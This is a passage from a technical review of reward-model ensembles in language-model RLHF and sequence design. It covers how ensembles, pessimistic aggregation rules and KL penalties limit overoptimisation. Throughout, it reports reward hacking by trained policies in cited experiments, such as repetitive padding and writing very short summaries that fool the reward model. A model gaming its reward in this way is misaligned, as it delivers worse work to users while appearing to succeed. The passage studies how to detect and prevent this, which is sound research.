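Designing a protein or a strand of DNA raises the same problem in one step. Laboratory tests are slow, so a surrogate model is used to predict how well a sequence will work. An optimiser then finds sequences that the surrogate overrates.

DyNA-PPO, which Angermueller, Dohan and colleagues presented in 2020, trains a policy to generate sequences over several rounds of measurement. After each round, it fits models ranging from simple to complex to the results and tests them on held-out measurements. The models that pass an accuracy threshold form an ensemble, and the policy trains on their average prediction until their predictions differ too much. If no model passes, the policy learns only from real measurements. On tasks such as designing DNA that binds to a given protein, DyNA-PPO did significantly better than existing methods when accurate modelling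 was possible, and no worse otherwise.

Design-Bench, a set of test problems by Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022), covers the harder case in which no further measurements are available. Its tasks include designing DNA sequences and robot shapes. Some of its simple baselines follow the gradient of the mean or minimum of an ensemble of surrogates, and simple gradient methods like these were competitive with more elaborate ones.

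### What carries over to rewards for language models

Training a language model on a learned reward is usually more like sequence design than Q-learning. The policy writes a whole response, the reward model scores it once, and the score does not become a target for training the reward model. Selection still inflates the score, but the overestimation is not multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). PPO's value network doesn't compound the overestimation either, because it predicts an average rather than taking a maximum. Overestimation would compound if developers trained a language model by Q-learning over tokens or over the turns of a long task.

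The lessons from offline reinforcement learning carry over most directly. A reward model trained once on a fixed set of comparisons gets no correction when it overrates a response, so the policy can keep exploiting the error, just as an offline agent can with an action missing from its data. ME-TRPO alternates between practice in learned environments and collecting real data. The equivalent for reward models is collecting new comparisons during training, which Christiano and colleagues also found necessary.

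Tuning the ensemble size to remove bias makes less sense for scoring single responses than for Q-learning. In Q-learning, a target that is too low in one state and accurate in another can steer the agent toward the wrong state. When we choose between responses to one prompt, only the accuracy of the ranking matters. If five members have independent standard normal errors, the minimum has an error variance of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for the mean. Choosing by the minimum therefore gives worse responses, even though it inflates the estimate of the winner's reward less. The minimum is worthwhile for a reward model only if the members disagree more on the responses that the mean overrates.

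Double Q-learning shows the same difference between estimating value accurately and choosing well. In the earlier example with 100 responses, one reward model picks a response with a score of 3.55 and a true quality of 1.77. A second, independent model would score that response 1.77 on average, which corrects the estimate but doesn't change the choice. Averaging the two models' scores before choosing would raise the true quality of the chosen response to 2.05, but its score would still be too high, at 3.07. In Q-learning, the unbiased estimate is useful even when the choice stays the same, because it is used in the next target. For language models, this suggests keeping one reward model out of the ensemble to monitor training, although that model won't reveal any error it shares with the others.

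REDQ's random pairs can be applied to rewards by taking the minimum score in each pair of ensemble members and averaging over all pairs. The minimum of two scores equals their mean minus half the gap between them, so this average is the ensemble's mean minus half the average gap between members. The rule is mildly pessimistic, needs no tuning, and does not become more pessimistic as the ensemble grows. Response B in the previous section, with scores of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 6.0 and 1.4, gets 1.04. The 6.0 has no influence because it is never the lower score in a pair. Response A gets 1.96 and ranks first.

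Drawing a random member for each prediction, as ME-TRPO does, helps much less with reward models, because its benefit came from changing models many times within one trajectory. When each response gets a single score, the expected reward is the ensemble's mean, and the random draw only adds noise. The 70% rule still makes sense as a signal to stop training when too few members predict an improvement.

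EDAC's method doesn't transfer directly to language models, because a policy can't change a word by a small amount the way a robot can change the force of a motor. But ensembles of reward models have the same underlying problem, since members that agree on the training data may also agree, without justification, on responses just outside it.

An ensemble of value functions measures uncertainty about the consequences of a policy's actions, but assumes the reward is correct. If all the critics learn from the same faulty reward, they may agree on the value of exploiting it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) therefore gives less weight to a reward when the critics disagree about an action's value or when human raters disagree about its reward. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds, in a comparison with nine other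 algorithms, including EDAC. However, the raters were simulated, and the method assumes that larger errors in the reward come with more disagreement, so it offers no protection when critics and raters agree on a wrong reward.

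## What ensembles gained in language-model training

Ensembles have clearly helped small reward models that learned from noisy labels. In later comparisons with larger models, they usually beat PPO with one reward model or delayed its decline, but newer methods that need only one reward model did better. Pessimistic rules for combining the ensemble's rewards have mostly beaten averaging in PPO, but hardly differed from it in best-of-n.

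### The first experiment

Coste and colleagues were the first to test whether ensembles reduce overoptimisation in language models. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, an openly available family of language models. They built proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters from the same family. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences supplied the gold reward. This model also labelled a pair of responses to each of 46,000 prompts. In the noisy version of the dataset, 25% of the labels were wrong.

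Each ensemble had five members trained on the same comparisons with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, and it determined the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training data.

In best-of-n with 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over the average single model when the labels were correct, and by about 75% when a quarter were wrong. With correct labels, overoptimisation was hard to produce within 12,500 samples, so most of the 30% probably came from choosing better responses rather than preventing a decline. With noisy labels, the gold reward eventually fell when the ensemble's scores were averaged, but not when the lowest score was used or a variance penalty was applied.

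Win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains in reward, which depend on where the reward scale has its zero. With noisy labels, the response chosen by the mean beat a single model's choice 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty. The mean did almost as well as the other two, even though it had overoptimised. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the win rate was 72.3% for the mean and 73.8% for the variance penalty, so ensembles remained useful when the reward model was almost as large as the policy.

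The differences between the rules were clearer with PPO. With the smallest reward models and noisy labels, the mean won only 50.8% of comparisons with a single model, while the minimum won 57.9% and the variance penalty 59.0%. With the largest reward models, the mean won 56.2% and the variance penalty 63.1%.

The two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation in PPO but did not stop it by themselves. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. With the small penalty, the ensemble runs stayed close to their best gold reward even when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

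In the sample responses, the ensembles prevented repetitive padding but did not make the facts reliable. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model gave the right one and then repeated, with small variations, that it was a major hub for many airlines. The two policies trained with the pessimistic rules gave shorter and more varied answers, but one put the airport 43 miles from the city and the other put it 70 miles to the east. The airport is about 14 miles south of Seattle.

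When the labels were noisy, disagreement between members grew much more slowly under the variance penalty. With correct labels, the variance started much lower, but it still almost tripled during PPO on the mean and rose only slightly with the penalty. This fits the idea that training on the mean pushes the policy towards responses that only some members overrate. However, the penalty directly rewards low variance, so the gold reward is better evidence that the penalty worked.

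### Why random label errors suit ensembles

If a random quarter of the gold model's labels are wrong, the better response is still preferred 75% of the time, which the Bradley–Terry model represents as a reward difference of log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. Without errors, the difference could grow without limit. Random errors therefore shrink the differences a reward model has to learn but do not reverse them.

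With limited data, a reward model also learns accidental patterns from the wrong labels. All five members were trained on the same wrong labels, but their different seeds probably led them to learn somewhat different patterns, and averaging can remove the ones they don't share. Averaging may help less with human mistakes. If raters consistently favour confident answers, for example, every member can learn to overrate confidence.

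An ensemble also saves developers from guessing which reward model will avoid overoptimisation. Coste and colleagues found that loss on held-out comparisons did not predict this. The model with the highest loss did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did.

### Ensembles against newer methods

Two studies from 2025 used ensembles as a baseline for new methods. In both, the reward models learned from existing preference datasets rather than from a gold model's labels, and language models judged the results.

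Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, looked for signs of reward hacking inside the policy. They define a layer's energy loss as the energy of its input minus the energy of its output, where energy is the sum of the absolute values of the activations. Energy loss in the final layer rose during PPO, and it rose most on responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking. Their method, EPPO, uses one reward model and subtracts from its reward a penalty proportional to how much the energy loss has changed relative to the starting model.

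GPT-4 then compared EPPO's responses with those of other methods, all based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The table gives the percentage of comparisons EPPO won minus the percentage it lost, so a smaller number means the other method did better against EPPO.

| Competitor | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | General instructions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63 | 58 | 48 | 72 |
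| PPO, one reward model | 69 | 68 | 56 | 53 |
| PPO with KL penalty, one reward model | 48 | 25 | 31 | 39 |
| Ensemble, mean | 55 | 55 | 41 | 32 |
| Ensemble, minimum | 33 | 50 | 22 | 38 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 49 | 52 | 28 | 16 |

On every test, all three ensembles did better against EPPO than plain PPO did. But plain PPO was a weak baseline. On the three dialogue tests, EPPO beat plain PPO by more than it beat the starting model, which suggests that PPO training had made the policy worse.

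A single reward model with a KL penalty was a much stronger baseline. It did better than the mean ensemble on all three dialogue tests and better than every ensemble on harmlessness. The ensemble minimum did better than the KL penalty on helpfulness and general instructions, and the variance penalty did much better than it on summaries. An ensemble therefore did not always outperform a well-chosen KL penalty, which needs no extra reward models.

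EPPO beat every ensemble on every test. InfoRM, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, trains one reward model to discard information irrelevant to preferences. EPPO's lead over InfoRM was between 13 and 28 points, and smaller on each test than its lead over any ensemble, which suggests that InfoRM also outperforms the ensembles. However, the tests did not compare the methods other than EPPO directly with each other, and a judge's preferences may not be consistent enough to rank them by their results against EPPO.

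Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, had one reward model estimate its own uncertainty. For each response, their model (PURM) outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution of rewards. The probability that response 1 is preferred to response 2 is the average of the sigmoid function over

z ~ N(μ₁ − μ₂, σ₁² + σ₂²).

Training widens the distributions where the model ranks a pair incorrectly. Suppose the model scores the preferred response two points below the other. With no uncertainty, it gives the correct label a probability of 12%. If the difference has a standard deviation of two, the probability rises to about 22%, which lowers the loss. When the model ranks the pair correctly, a narrower distribution lowers the loss instead.

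PURM then measures how much a response's distribution overlaps with those of other recent responses, and subtracts a multiple of the average overlap from the reward. In the experiment, PPO trained a 3-billion-parameter policy using reward models with 8 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members. A smaller version of GPT-4o judged the policy's responses against GPT-4o's. The table also gives accuracy on RewardBench, a fixed set of comparisons.

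| Reward | RewardBench accuracy | Peak win rate | Training step at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 82.9% | 49.1% | 640 |
| Ensemble, mean | 84.8% | 47.0% | 896 |
| Ensemble, minimum | 82.4% | 50.3% | 896 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 84.0% | 47.8% | 896 |
| PURM | 84.2% | 54.7% | 960 |

The ensembles let the policy improve for 40% more steps, but they did not clearly raise its peak. Only the minimum beat the single model, by 1.2 points, and Sun and colleagues give no margins of error. PURM beat the best ensemble by a more substantial 4.4 points. It also peaked later, but possibly by only one evaluation, since all the reported steps are multiples of 64.

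The mean ensemble was the most accurate on RewardBench but led to the lowest peak. Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons was therefore a poor predictor of how well a reward model worked once a policy was trained against it.

The comparison may also favour PURM. Sun and colleagues took the ensemble's penalty weight of 0.5 from the earlier experiment with much smaller reward models, but tried several weights for their own method. The best weight for a variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores, so 0.5 may have been a poor choice for the new models.

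### An audit of every combination

Comparing one small ensemble with one large ensemble can confuse the effect of size with the effect of adding a better model. Afrin and Shihab avoided this in their experiment on maths problems by testing all 31 combinations of five reward models and averaging the results for each size. The 120 problems described earlier were the final test set, out of 320 in total.

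Using five reward models instead of one reduced overestimation by 0.107 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139). The quality of the chosen answer rose by only 0.028, the gain of 2.8 percentage points mentioned earlier.

The audit also compared six rules using all five reward models. The mean chose a correct answer for 12 of the 120 problems. The minimum, an uncertainty penalty and a weighted average that accounts for correlated errors each got 13 right. CARE, a method that tries to infer hidden causes of shared errors, got 11, and the reward model that had performed best on separate problems got 9. None of the differences from the mean was statistically reliable.

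The rules differed more in how much they overestimated the chosen answer. The best single model overestimated it by 0.104 more than the mean did. Of the other rules, only the weighted average did no worse than the mean. The minimum overestimated more than the mean because the audit centred the scores first. Centring cancels any reduction that applies equally to all answers, and the minimum's remaining scores are noisier than the mean's.

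These results come from one task and a weak policy, a 360-million-parameter model that rarely answered correctly. Perfect selection would have found a correct answer for about 44 of the 120 test problems, and even the best rules missed most of these. The search was also light, since best-of-32 moves the policy by at most 2.5 nats.

### How many members are enough

Coste and colleagues found a noticeable improvement from three members to four, but usually little from four to five. At an error correlation of 0.5, the formula for effective size gives similarly small increases for both additions, from 1.50 to 1.60 with the fourth member and from 1.60 to 1.67 with the fifth. This fits the small gain from the fifth, but the larger improvement from the fourth may depend on which model they added.

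Self-rewarding training gives similar results, although its ensembles contain policies instead of reward models. A policy answers the same maths problem several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. If the most common answer is wrong, this method rewards the mistake. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained several policies together and had them vote on the answer.

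Each problem received 16 answers in total, divided among the members. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 37.5% with two members, 37.6% with four and 37.2% with eight. A single policy rewarded for matching its own majority answer reached 33.0%, and training with the correct answers reached 38.9%. Memory use grew roughly in proportion to the number of members. With eight members, each policy produced only two answers per problem, so its estimate of the majority answer was very noisy. Doubling the total to 32 answers raised accuracy with four members to 37.9%.

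On simpler arithmetic problems with a 3-billion-parameter policy, accuracy rose from 58.7% with two ensemble members to 62.3% with four, but eight reached only 61.9%. Tan and colleagues also adjusted the rewards and the choice of training examples, so voting does not explain all of the advantage over a single policy. In a test that separated these changes on a smaller policy, voting across the ensemble raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.6%, and the other changes raised it further to 71.5%.

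Ensembles of two to five members gave most of the benefit in these experiments. The best number would probably be higher if the members' errors were less correlated.

### Why studies disagree about pessimistic rules

The results differ partly because PPO optimises more strongly than best-of-n. Best-of-n may sample a response that one ensemble member badly overrates, but only PPO can train the policy to produce more such responses. In the first experiment, with 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-n, the minimum and the variance penalty scored within about half a point of the mean. In PPO, the variance penalty beat the mean by seven to eight points with both the smallest and the largest reward models. The maths audit used only best-of-n, so its near-tie does not show that the mean is just as safe in PPO.

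Pessimism also helps only when disagreement is informative. Sun and colleagues found that their ensemble's members disagreed by similar amounts on ordinary chat and on text unlike the training data, including legal questions and Chinese and Japanese text. A nearly uniform penalty hardly changes which response scores highest. If the researchers did not centre the members' scores first, arbitrary offsets could have hidden real differences in disagreement. The members may also have been too alike, since large reward models that start from the same pretrained network can make the same mistakes.

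Pessimistic rules still helped when Coste and colleagues increased the reward models from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, so reward-model size does not explain the results by itself. Their experiment also differed from that of Sun and colleagues in the training data, the judge and the size of the reward model relative to the policy, so we cannot attribute the smaller gain to any one of these.

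The rules themselves differ in how pessimistic they are. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing the single score with a probability distribution over rewards, and deriving the training reward from one principle. One option is robust optimisation, which looks for the reweighting of the possible rewards that gives the lowest average, but adds a cost τ for each nat of KL divergence from the original weights. For J equally weighted scores, the result is

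−τ · log[(1/J) · Σ exp(−rⱼ/τ)].

A very large τ gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum. If the scores are close together compared with τ, the formula is approximately the mean minus V/(2τ), where V is their variance. The variance penalty with λ = 0.5 therefore corresponds to τ = 1.

The approximation becomes inaccurate when one member's score is far from the others. Response B in the earlier example had scores of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 6.0 and 1.4. With τ = 1, the exact formula gives 1.33, but the variance penalty gives 0.18, which is lower than every member's score. A study that uses the variance penalty may be testing much stronger pessimism than intended, especially if a few members give extreme scores. This may help explain why the ranking of the minimum and the variance penalty differs between tests.

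Some evidence supports leaning towards low estimates. In a controlled experiment with self-generated rewards, Tan and colleagues kept the total reward error constant and varied its direction. Policies ended up more accurate when the errors were mostly underestimates than when they were mostly overestimates. Rewards that are too low weaken the push towards good answers, whereas rewards that are too high reinforce bad ones.

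Pessimism can also come from earlier training, before the policy is optimised against the ensemble. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that this can make reward hacking worse. They used direct preference optimisation to train a 14-billion-parameter policy at three values of β, which controls how close the policy stays to its starting point. They then optimised each version against the mean of three smaller reward models. Their measure of damage from reward hacking rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8, and the reward models' average disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.09.

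This is weak evidence. Three values fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The versions with a higher β also had a stronger KL penalty in the second stage, so the first stage may not have caused the difference. The damage measure includes only periods when the proxy reward had grown more than true accuracy, relative to their starting values, and for most of training, accuracy had grown more. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a higher β makes the policy's responses less varied, but the proof in their appendix implies the reverse, and the variety they measured was almost the same in all three versions. They also did not compare the ensemble with a single reward model or try another aggregation rule.

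The source of the labels also matters, because ensembles handle random label errors better than the consistent biases that human labels can contain. This may partly explain why ensembles looked better in the first experiment than in later ones, although no study has changed only the source of the labels. Coste and colleagues also collected all their comparisons before training the policy, and left open whether ensembles would help as much if developers kept retraining the reward models on new human feedback.

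## How members are initialised and made to differ

Averaging removes only the errors that members do not share, so the benefit of an ensemble depends on how its members differ. A fine-tuning ensemble, which takes the least compute, starts every member from the same pretrained model and changes only the random seed for later training. Pretraining ensembles, whose members start from separately pretrained models, did better in a large comparison by Eisenstein and colleagues. With either method, all members still share some errors, and the accuracy of the starting model can matter more than the differences between members.

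### Five sources of difference

The table lists five ways to make members differ, roughly from weakest to strongest. Developers often combine them, and members with different data or settings usually have different seeds too.

| What varies | What the members share | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First weights of the output layer, order of the data | Pretrained model, comparisons, settings | None |
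| Sample of the comparisons | Pretrained model, settings, source of the comparisons | Each member sees fewer distinct comparisons |
| Learning rate, length of training and other settings | Pretrained model, comparisons | Some members have worse settings |
| Pretraining seed | Architecture, pretraining corpus, comparisons | Little, if all the pretraining runs go equally well |
| Model family | Comparisons, much of the public text used in pretraining | Weaker families lower the average |

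Members that differ only in their random seeds diverge during fine-tuning, but they start from the same representation of language and tend to stay close to it. Varying the settings may make them differ more. However, only one combination of settings is the best, so some members will be trained with worse ones, and settings that change the scale of the scores make the members harder to combine. There seems to be little direct evidence on how much varied settings help reward models, so their place in the middle of the table is a guess.

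Pretraining members separately gives them different features for interpreting the comparisons. Members from different families also differ in architecture and pretraining data. In Afrin and Shihab's measurements, two DeBERTa models were equivalent to at most 1.16 independent ones. Four such models would be equivalent to about 1.26 at the same correlation, while their four models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5. This suggests that mixing families helps, but it doesn't show that it helps more than using different pretraining seeds.

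None of the five methods removes the raters' own biases, which every member can learn, whatever its family.

### Why full data often beats resampling

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, trains each member on its own random sample of the data. The usual version draws N comparisons with replacement from a dataset of N. The chance of never drawing a particular comparison is (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as N grows, so each member trains on about 63% of the distinct comparisons. The table compares bagging with other ways of dividing the data.

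| Method | Share of comparisons each member sees | Share that any two members both see |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | 100% | 100% |
| Bootstrap | 63% | 40% |
| Random half for each member | 50% | 25% |
| Separate fifths | 20% | 0% |

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommended training every network on all the data. They drew on earlier theory about random forests (ensembles of decision trees). That theory bounds an ensemble's error in terms of its members' strength and the correlation between them, so a good source of randomness lowers the correlation without weakening the members.

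Neural networks trained on the same data can already differ, because their loss has many local optima and different starting weights and data orders lead to different ones. Bagging adds some variety but leaves each member with fewer distinct training examples, and it made the results worse in the experiments of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. *Deeply Uncertain* (2020), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty, found no improvement from adding it.

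The formula for the error variance of an average shows how resampling the training data can make an ensemble's mean less accurate, even when it makes the members' errors less correlated. Suppose that five members trained on all the data each have an error variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.6. Their mean has an error variance of 0.68. If resampling raises each member's variance to 1.2 and lowers the correlation to 0.5, the variance of the mean rises to 0.72. The correlation would have to fall below 0.46 for resampling to reduce the variance of the mean.

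Resampling is more useful when training has no randomness of its own. An example is an ensemble of linear heads, each of which computes the reward as a weighted sum of features from a frozen backbone. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in these weights, so if the comparisons determine every weight, all the heads converge to the same solution from any starting point and never disagree. Bagging or the penalties described below would make them differ.

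Giving each member a separate part of the data makes the members easier to analyse, which is why Barla and colleagues did it for their proof of pessimism. But it can severely weaken the members. Splitting 10,000 comparisons five ways leaves 2,000 for each member, and Gao and colleagues' reward models stayed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000.

### A negative result for fine-tuning ensembles

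The advice to rely on random starting weights came from work on networks trained from scratch. In a fine-tuning ensemble, all members start from the same pretrained weights except in the output layer, which is initialised randomly. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement between the members of such an ensemble is still a useful measure of uncertainty.

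The experiments trained language models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters on human comparisons of summaries. Each member received a new output layer, and training then updated the whole network. For each member, a random half of the comparisons had double weight and the other half had zero weight.

The first test was active learning, in which the system chooses which comparisons people should label. At each step it drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the most informative one, until it had 4,096 labels. Three ways of picking were no better than choosing at random: by the members' disagreement, by how close the ensemble's average prediction was to 50%, and by the score from a randomly selected member, with the highest-scoring comparison chosen.

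Active learning can fail for reasons unrelated to disagreement, for example because all the comparisons are about equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore also measured the quality of the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained one reward model on all the human comparisons, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities. They could then measure how wrong an ensemble was about each comparison.

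The rank correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, where disagreement accounted for 13% of the variation in error. Resampling the comparisons raised the correlation slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. The averaged predictions were well calibrated, so they gave an accurate estimate of the overall error rate, but disagreement was a poor guide to which predictions were wrong.

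Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. They saw a conflict between fine-tuning, which saves labels by keeping members close to a good starting point, and active learning, which needs members that differ to save labels. They suggested pretraining several smaller models instead of a single large one, but did not test this. They also studied only one task, summarisation, where random choice may be unusually hard to beat.

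### Five pretrainings, each fine-tuned five times

To test the effect of separate pretraining, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The runs differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and determined which part of a large web corpus the model was trained on. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

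The experiment had three tasks. Two used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between replies from a helpful assistant. The third scored news summaries for factual consistency with their source. The main judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same data as the smaller ones. Because it might make the same errors, the researchers also used PaLM 2, a general language model, to compare some of the responses.

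The 25 models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on dialogue, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A developer who saw only these figures would have no reason to prefer one model over another or to expect them to behave differently.

The models differed greatly when picking the best of many responses. The table shows how often two reward models picked the same response from 64 summaries or 32 replies. By chance, they would agree less than 4% of the time.

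| Parameters | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Dialogue, same pretraining | Dialogue, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 59% | 30% | 55% | 32% |
| 770 million | 55% | 26% | 51% | 32% |
| 3 billion | 43% | 26% | 47% | 35% |

Models with different pretraining agreed much less often than models with the same pretraining at every size. The gap narrowed as the models grew, mainly because large models with the same pretraining agreed less than small ones did. Different fine-tuning seeds may therefore produce more variety in larger models, although three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

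Eisenstein and colleagues also took the summary that each reward model scored highest out of 64 and rescored it with other reward models. With 3-billion-parameter models, this summary averaged 2.88 from the model that selected it, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. A random summary averaged 0.67. Rescoring with models that shared the same pretraining therefore exposed less than half as much overestimation as rescoring with models that did not (0.25 versus 0.53). Even the models with different pretraining probably missed some of the overestimation, because they were trained on the same comparisons.

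We can use these figures to estimate roughly how correlated the members are. If scores for one prompt are normal and equally spread, the correlation between two members' scores is the rise in the second member's score divided by the rise in the chooser's. This gives 0.89 for members with the same pretraining and 0.76 for members with different pretraining. Their errors are less correlated, because all members' scores partly reflect true quality. If quality accounted for half the variance in scores, which is an arbitrary assumption, the error correlations would be about 0.77 and 0.52. Five members would then be equivalent to 1.2 independent ones in a fine-tuning ensemble and 1.6 in a pretraining ensemble. In this example, separate pretraining helps considerably but still leaves the members far from independent.

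During reinforcement learning on summaries, agreement between the reward models' rankings of the policy's responses kept falling. It fell most when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower throughout for models with different pretraining.

### Win rates and aggregation rules

These differences affected the quality of the chosen responses. The table gives best-of-n win rates against the starting policy, as judged by the larger T5 model. Each ensemble has five members and averages their rewards.

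| Task | Parameters | One reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, n = 64 | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, n = 32 | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The pretraining ensemble did best in every row. In PaLM 2's evaluations, both kinds of ensemble also beat a single 3-billion-parameter reward model. The pretraining ensemble beat the fine-tuning ensemble on summaries, but the two did not differ significantly on dialogue.

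Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did, and separate pretraining sometimes helped much more. The next table shows the average reward the larger T5 model gave to dialogue policies trained against 220-million-parameter reward models. The ensembles again use the mean.

| KL penalty | One reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
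|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the choice of reward made little difference. As the penalty weakened, the policy trained on one reward model got steadily worse. The policy trained on the fine-tuning ensemble declined later but also collapsed, while the one trained on the pretraining ensemble declined much less. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the differences were smaller. Lowering the penalty from 0.025 to 0.01 reduced the single model's result from 2.32 to 2.25, while both ensembles' results still improved.

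On the factual-consistency task, ensembles helped only slightly, and separate pretraining made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues think every model rewarded the simple strategy of writing very short summaries. This was one of several kinds of reward hacking that persisted even in ensembles of separately pretrained models.

The aggregation rule mattered less than the choice of members. With 3-billion-parameter pretraining ensembles, best-of-n win rates on summaries were 90.0% for the mean, 89.5% for the mean minus one standard deviation, 88.9% for the median and 88.3% for the minimum. On dialogue, the win rate was 81.6% for the mean and between 79.2% and 79.8% for the other three. Pessimistic rules had a small advantage only on summaries with the smaller reward models. At 220 million parameters, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean raised the pretraining ensemble's win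 rate from 72.1% to 73.1%.

The mean also did about as well as the other rules in reinforcement learning, where Coste and colleagues had found a clear advantage for pessimistic rules. For dialogue policies trained against 3-billion-parameter pretraining ensembles with a penalty of 0.025, the reward was 2.55 with the mean, 2.54 with the median and 2.53 after subtracting the standard deviation. One possible reason is that all of Eisenstein and colleagues' runs had a KL penalty, which may have had some of the same effect as a pessimistic rule. Their labels also came from people instead of a gold model with random errors added. Subtracting the standard deviation can also shrink the differences between rewards, so the same KL penalty may keep the policy closer to its starting point. Comparing rules at one penalty therefore doesn't compare them at the same KL divergence.

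### Pulling members towards random starting points

Pretraining several models is often too expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to make members with the same backbone differ more. One method keeps each member near its own random starting weights. *RewardUQ* does this for an ensemble of small neural-network heads on a frozen backbone by adding

(λ/d) · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

to each head's loss, where θ contains the head's d weights, θ₀ is their random starting value and λ sets the strength of the pull. The penalty has little effect on weights that the comparisons determine precisely. Where the data have little influence, the weights stay near their starting values, which differ between members.

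A model with one weight shows how this turns missing data into disagreement. Suppose the weight is the predicted value of some quantity, and we have n measurements with average ȳ. Minimising the squared error plus k·(θ − θ₀)² gives

θ = (n·ȳ + k·θ₀) / (n + k).

Without data, members differ as much as their starting values do. With k = 1, nine measurements reduce that difference to a tenth.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives a stronger result for linear models with normal noise. If we also add fresh noise to each member's training labels, and match the noise and the strength of the pull to our assumptions about the data, the trained members are exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. Their spread then reflects the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data, although this guarantee does not hold for neural networks.

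For neural networks, Osband and colleagues preferred another method that gives the same result in the linear case. They add a fixed random function pⱼ to each member's trainable network fⱼ, so that the member's prediction is

fⱼ(x) + pⱼ(x).

Training changes only fⱼ, which learns to compensate for the random function on inputs covered by the training data. Suppose the correct value for a familiar input is 1, and two members' random functions give 0.5 and −0.5. Their trainable parts learn to output 0.5 and 1.5, so both members predict 1. On an unfamiliar input, the random functions might give 2 and −2. If the trainable parts still output 0.5 and 1.5, the predictions are 2.5 and −0.5, and the large gap indicates a lack of training data near that input.

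In their deep reinforcement-learning experiments, this worked significantly better than pulling the weights towards a random starting point. They suggest that a network's few outputs are easier to control than its many weights. The method also separates two jobs that starting weights otherwise do at once, helping the network learn and representing uncertainty.

Osband and colleagues used disagreement to encourage agents to explore, but a pessimistic reward could use it as a penalty. For reward models, the random functions would add an arbitrary offset to each member's scores for a prompt, so the developer would have to centre the scores before measuring disagreement. A random function computed from a shared backbone also cannot distinguish two responses with the same backbone features, so the members would still agree on those responses.

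### A diversity term for adapters

An adapter ensemble shares one frozen backbone and gives each member a small set of trainable weights. The usual adapter, LoRA, adds a product BA to a frozen weight matrix, where A has only a few rows and B only a few columns. A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so every adapter leaves the network unchanged at first. Members therefore begin with the same backbone features even if their random values in A differ.

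Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary adapter ensembles gave poor estimates of uncertainty. To make the members differ, they stack the A matrices of all members into one tall matrix 𝐀 and reward it for having rows that point in different directions. Training maximises

Σ log σ(r̄(x, y⁺) − r̄(x, y⁻)) + λ · (1/M) · Σ ‖𝐀‖\* / ‖𝐀‖F,

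where r̄ is the members' mean score and M is presumably the number of adapted layers. Zhai and colleagues print this expression as a loss, but both terms should be as large as possible.

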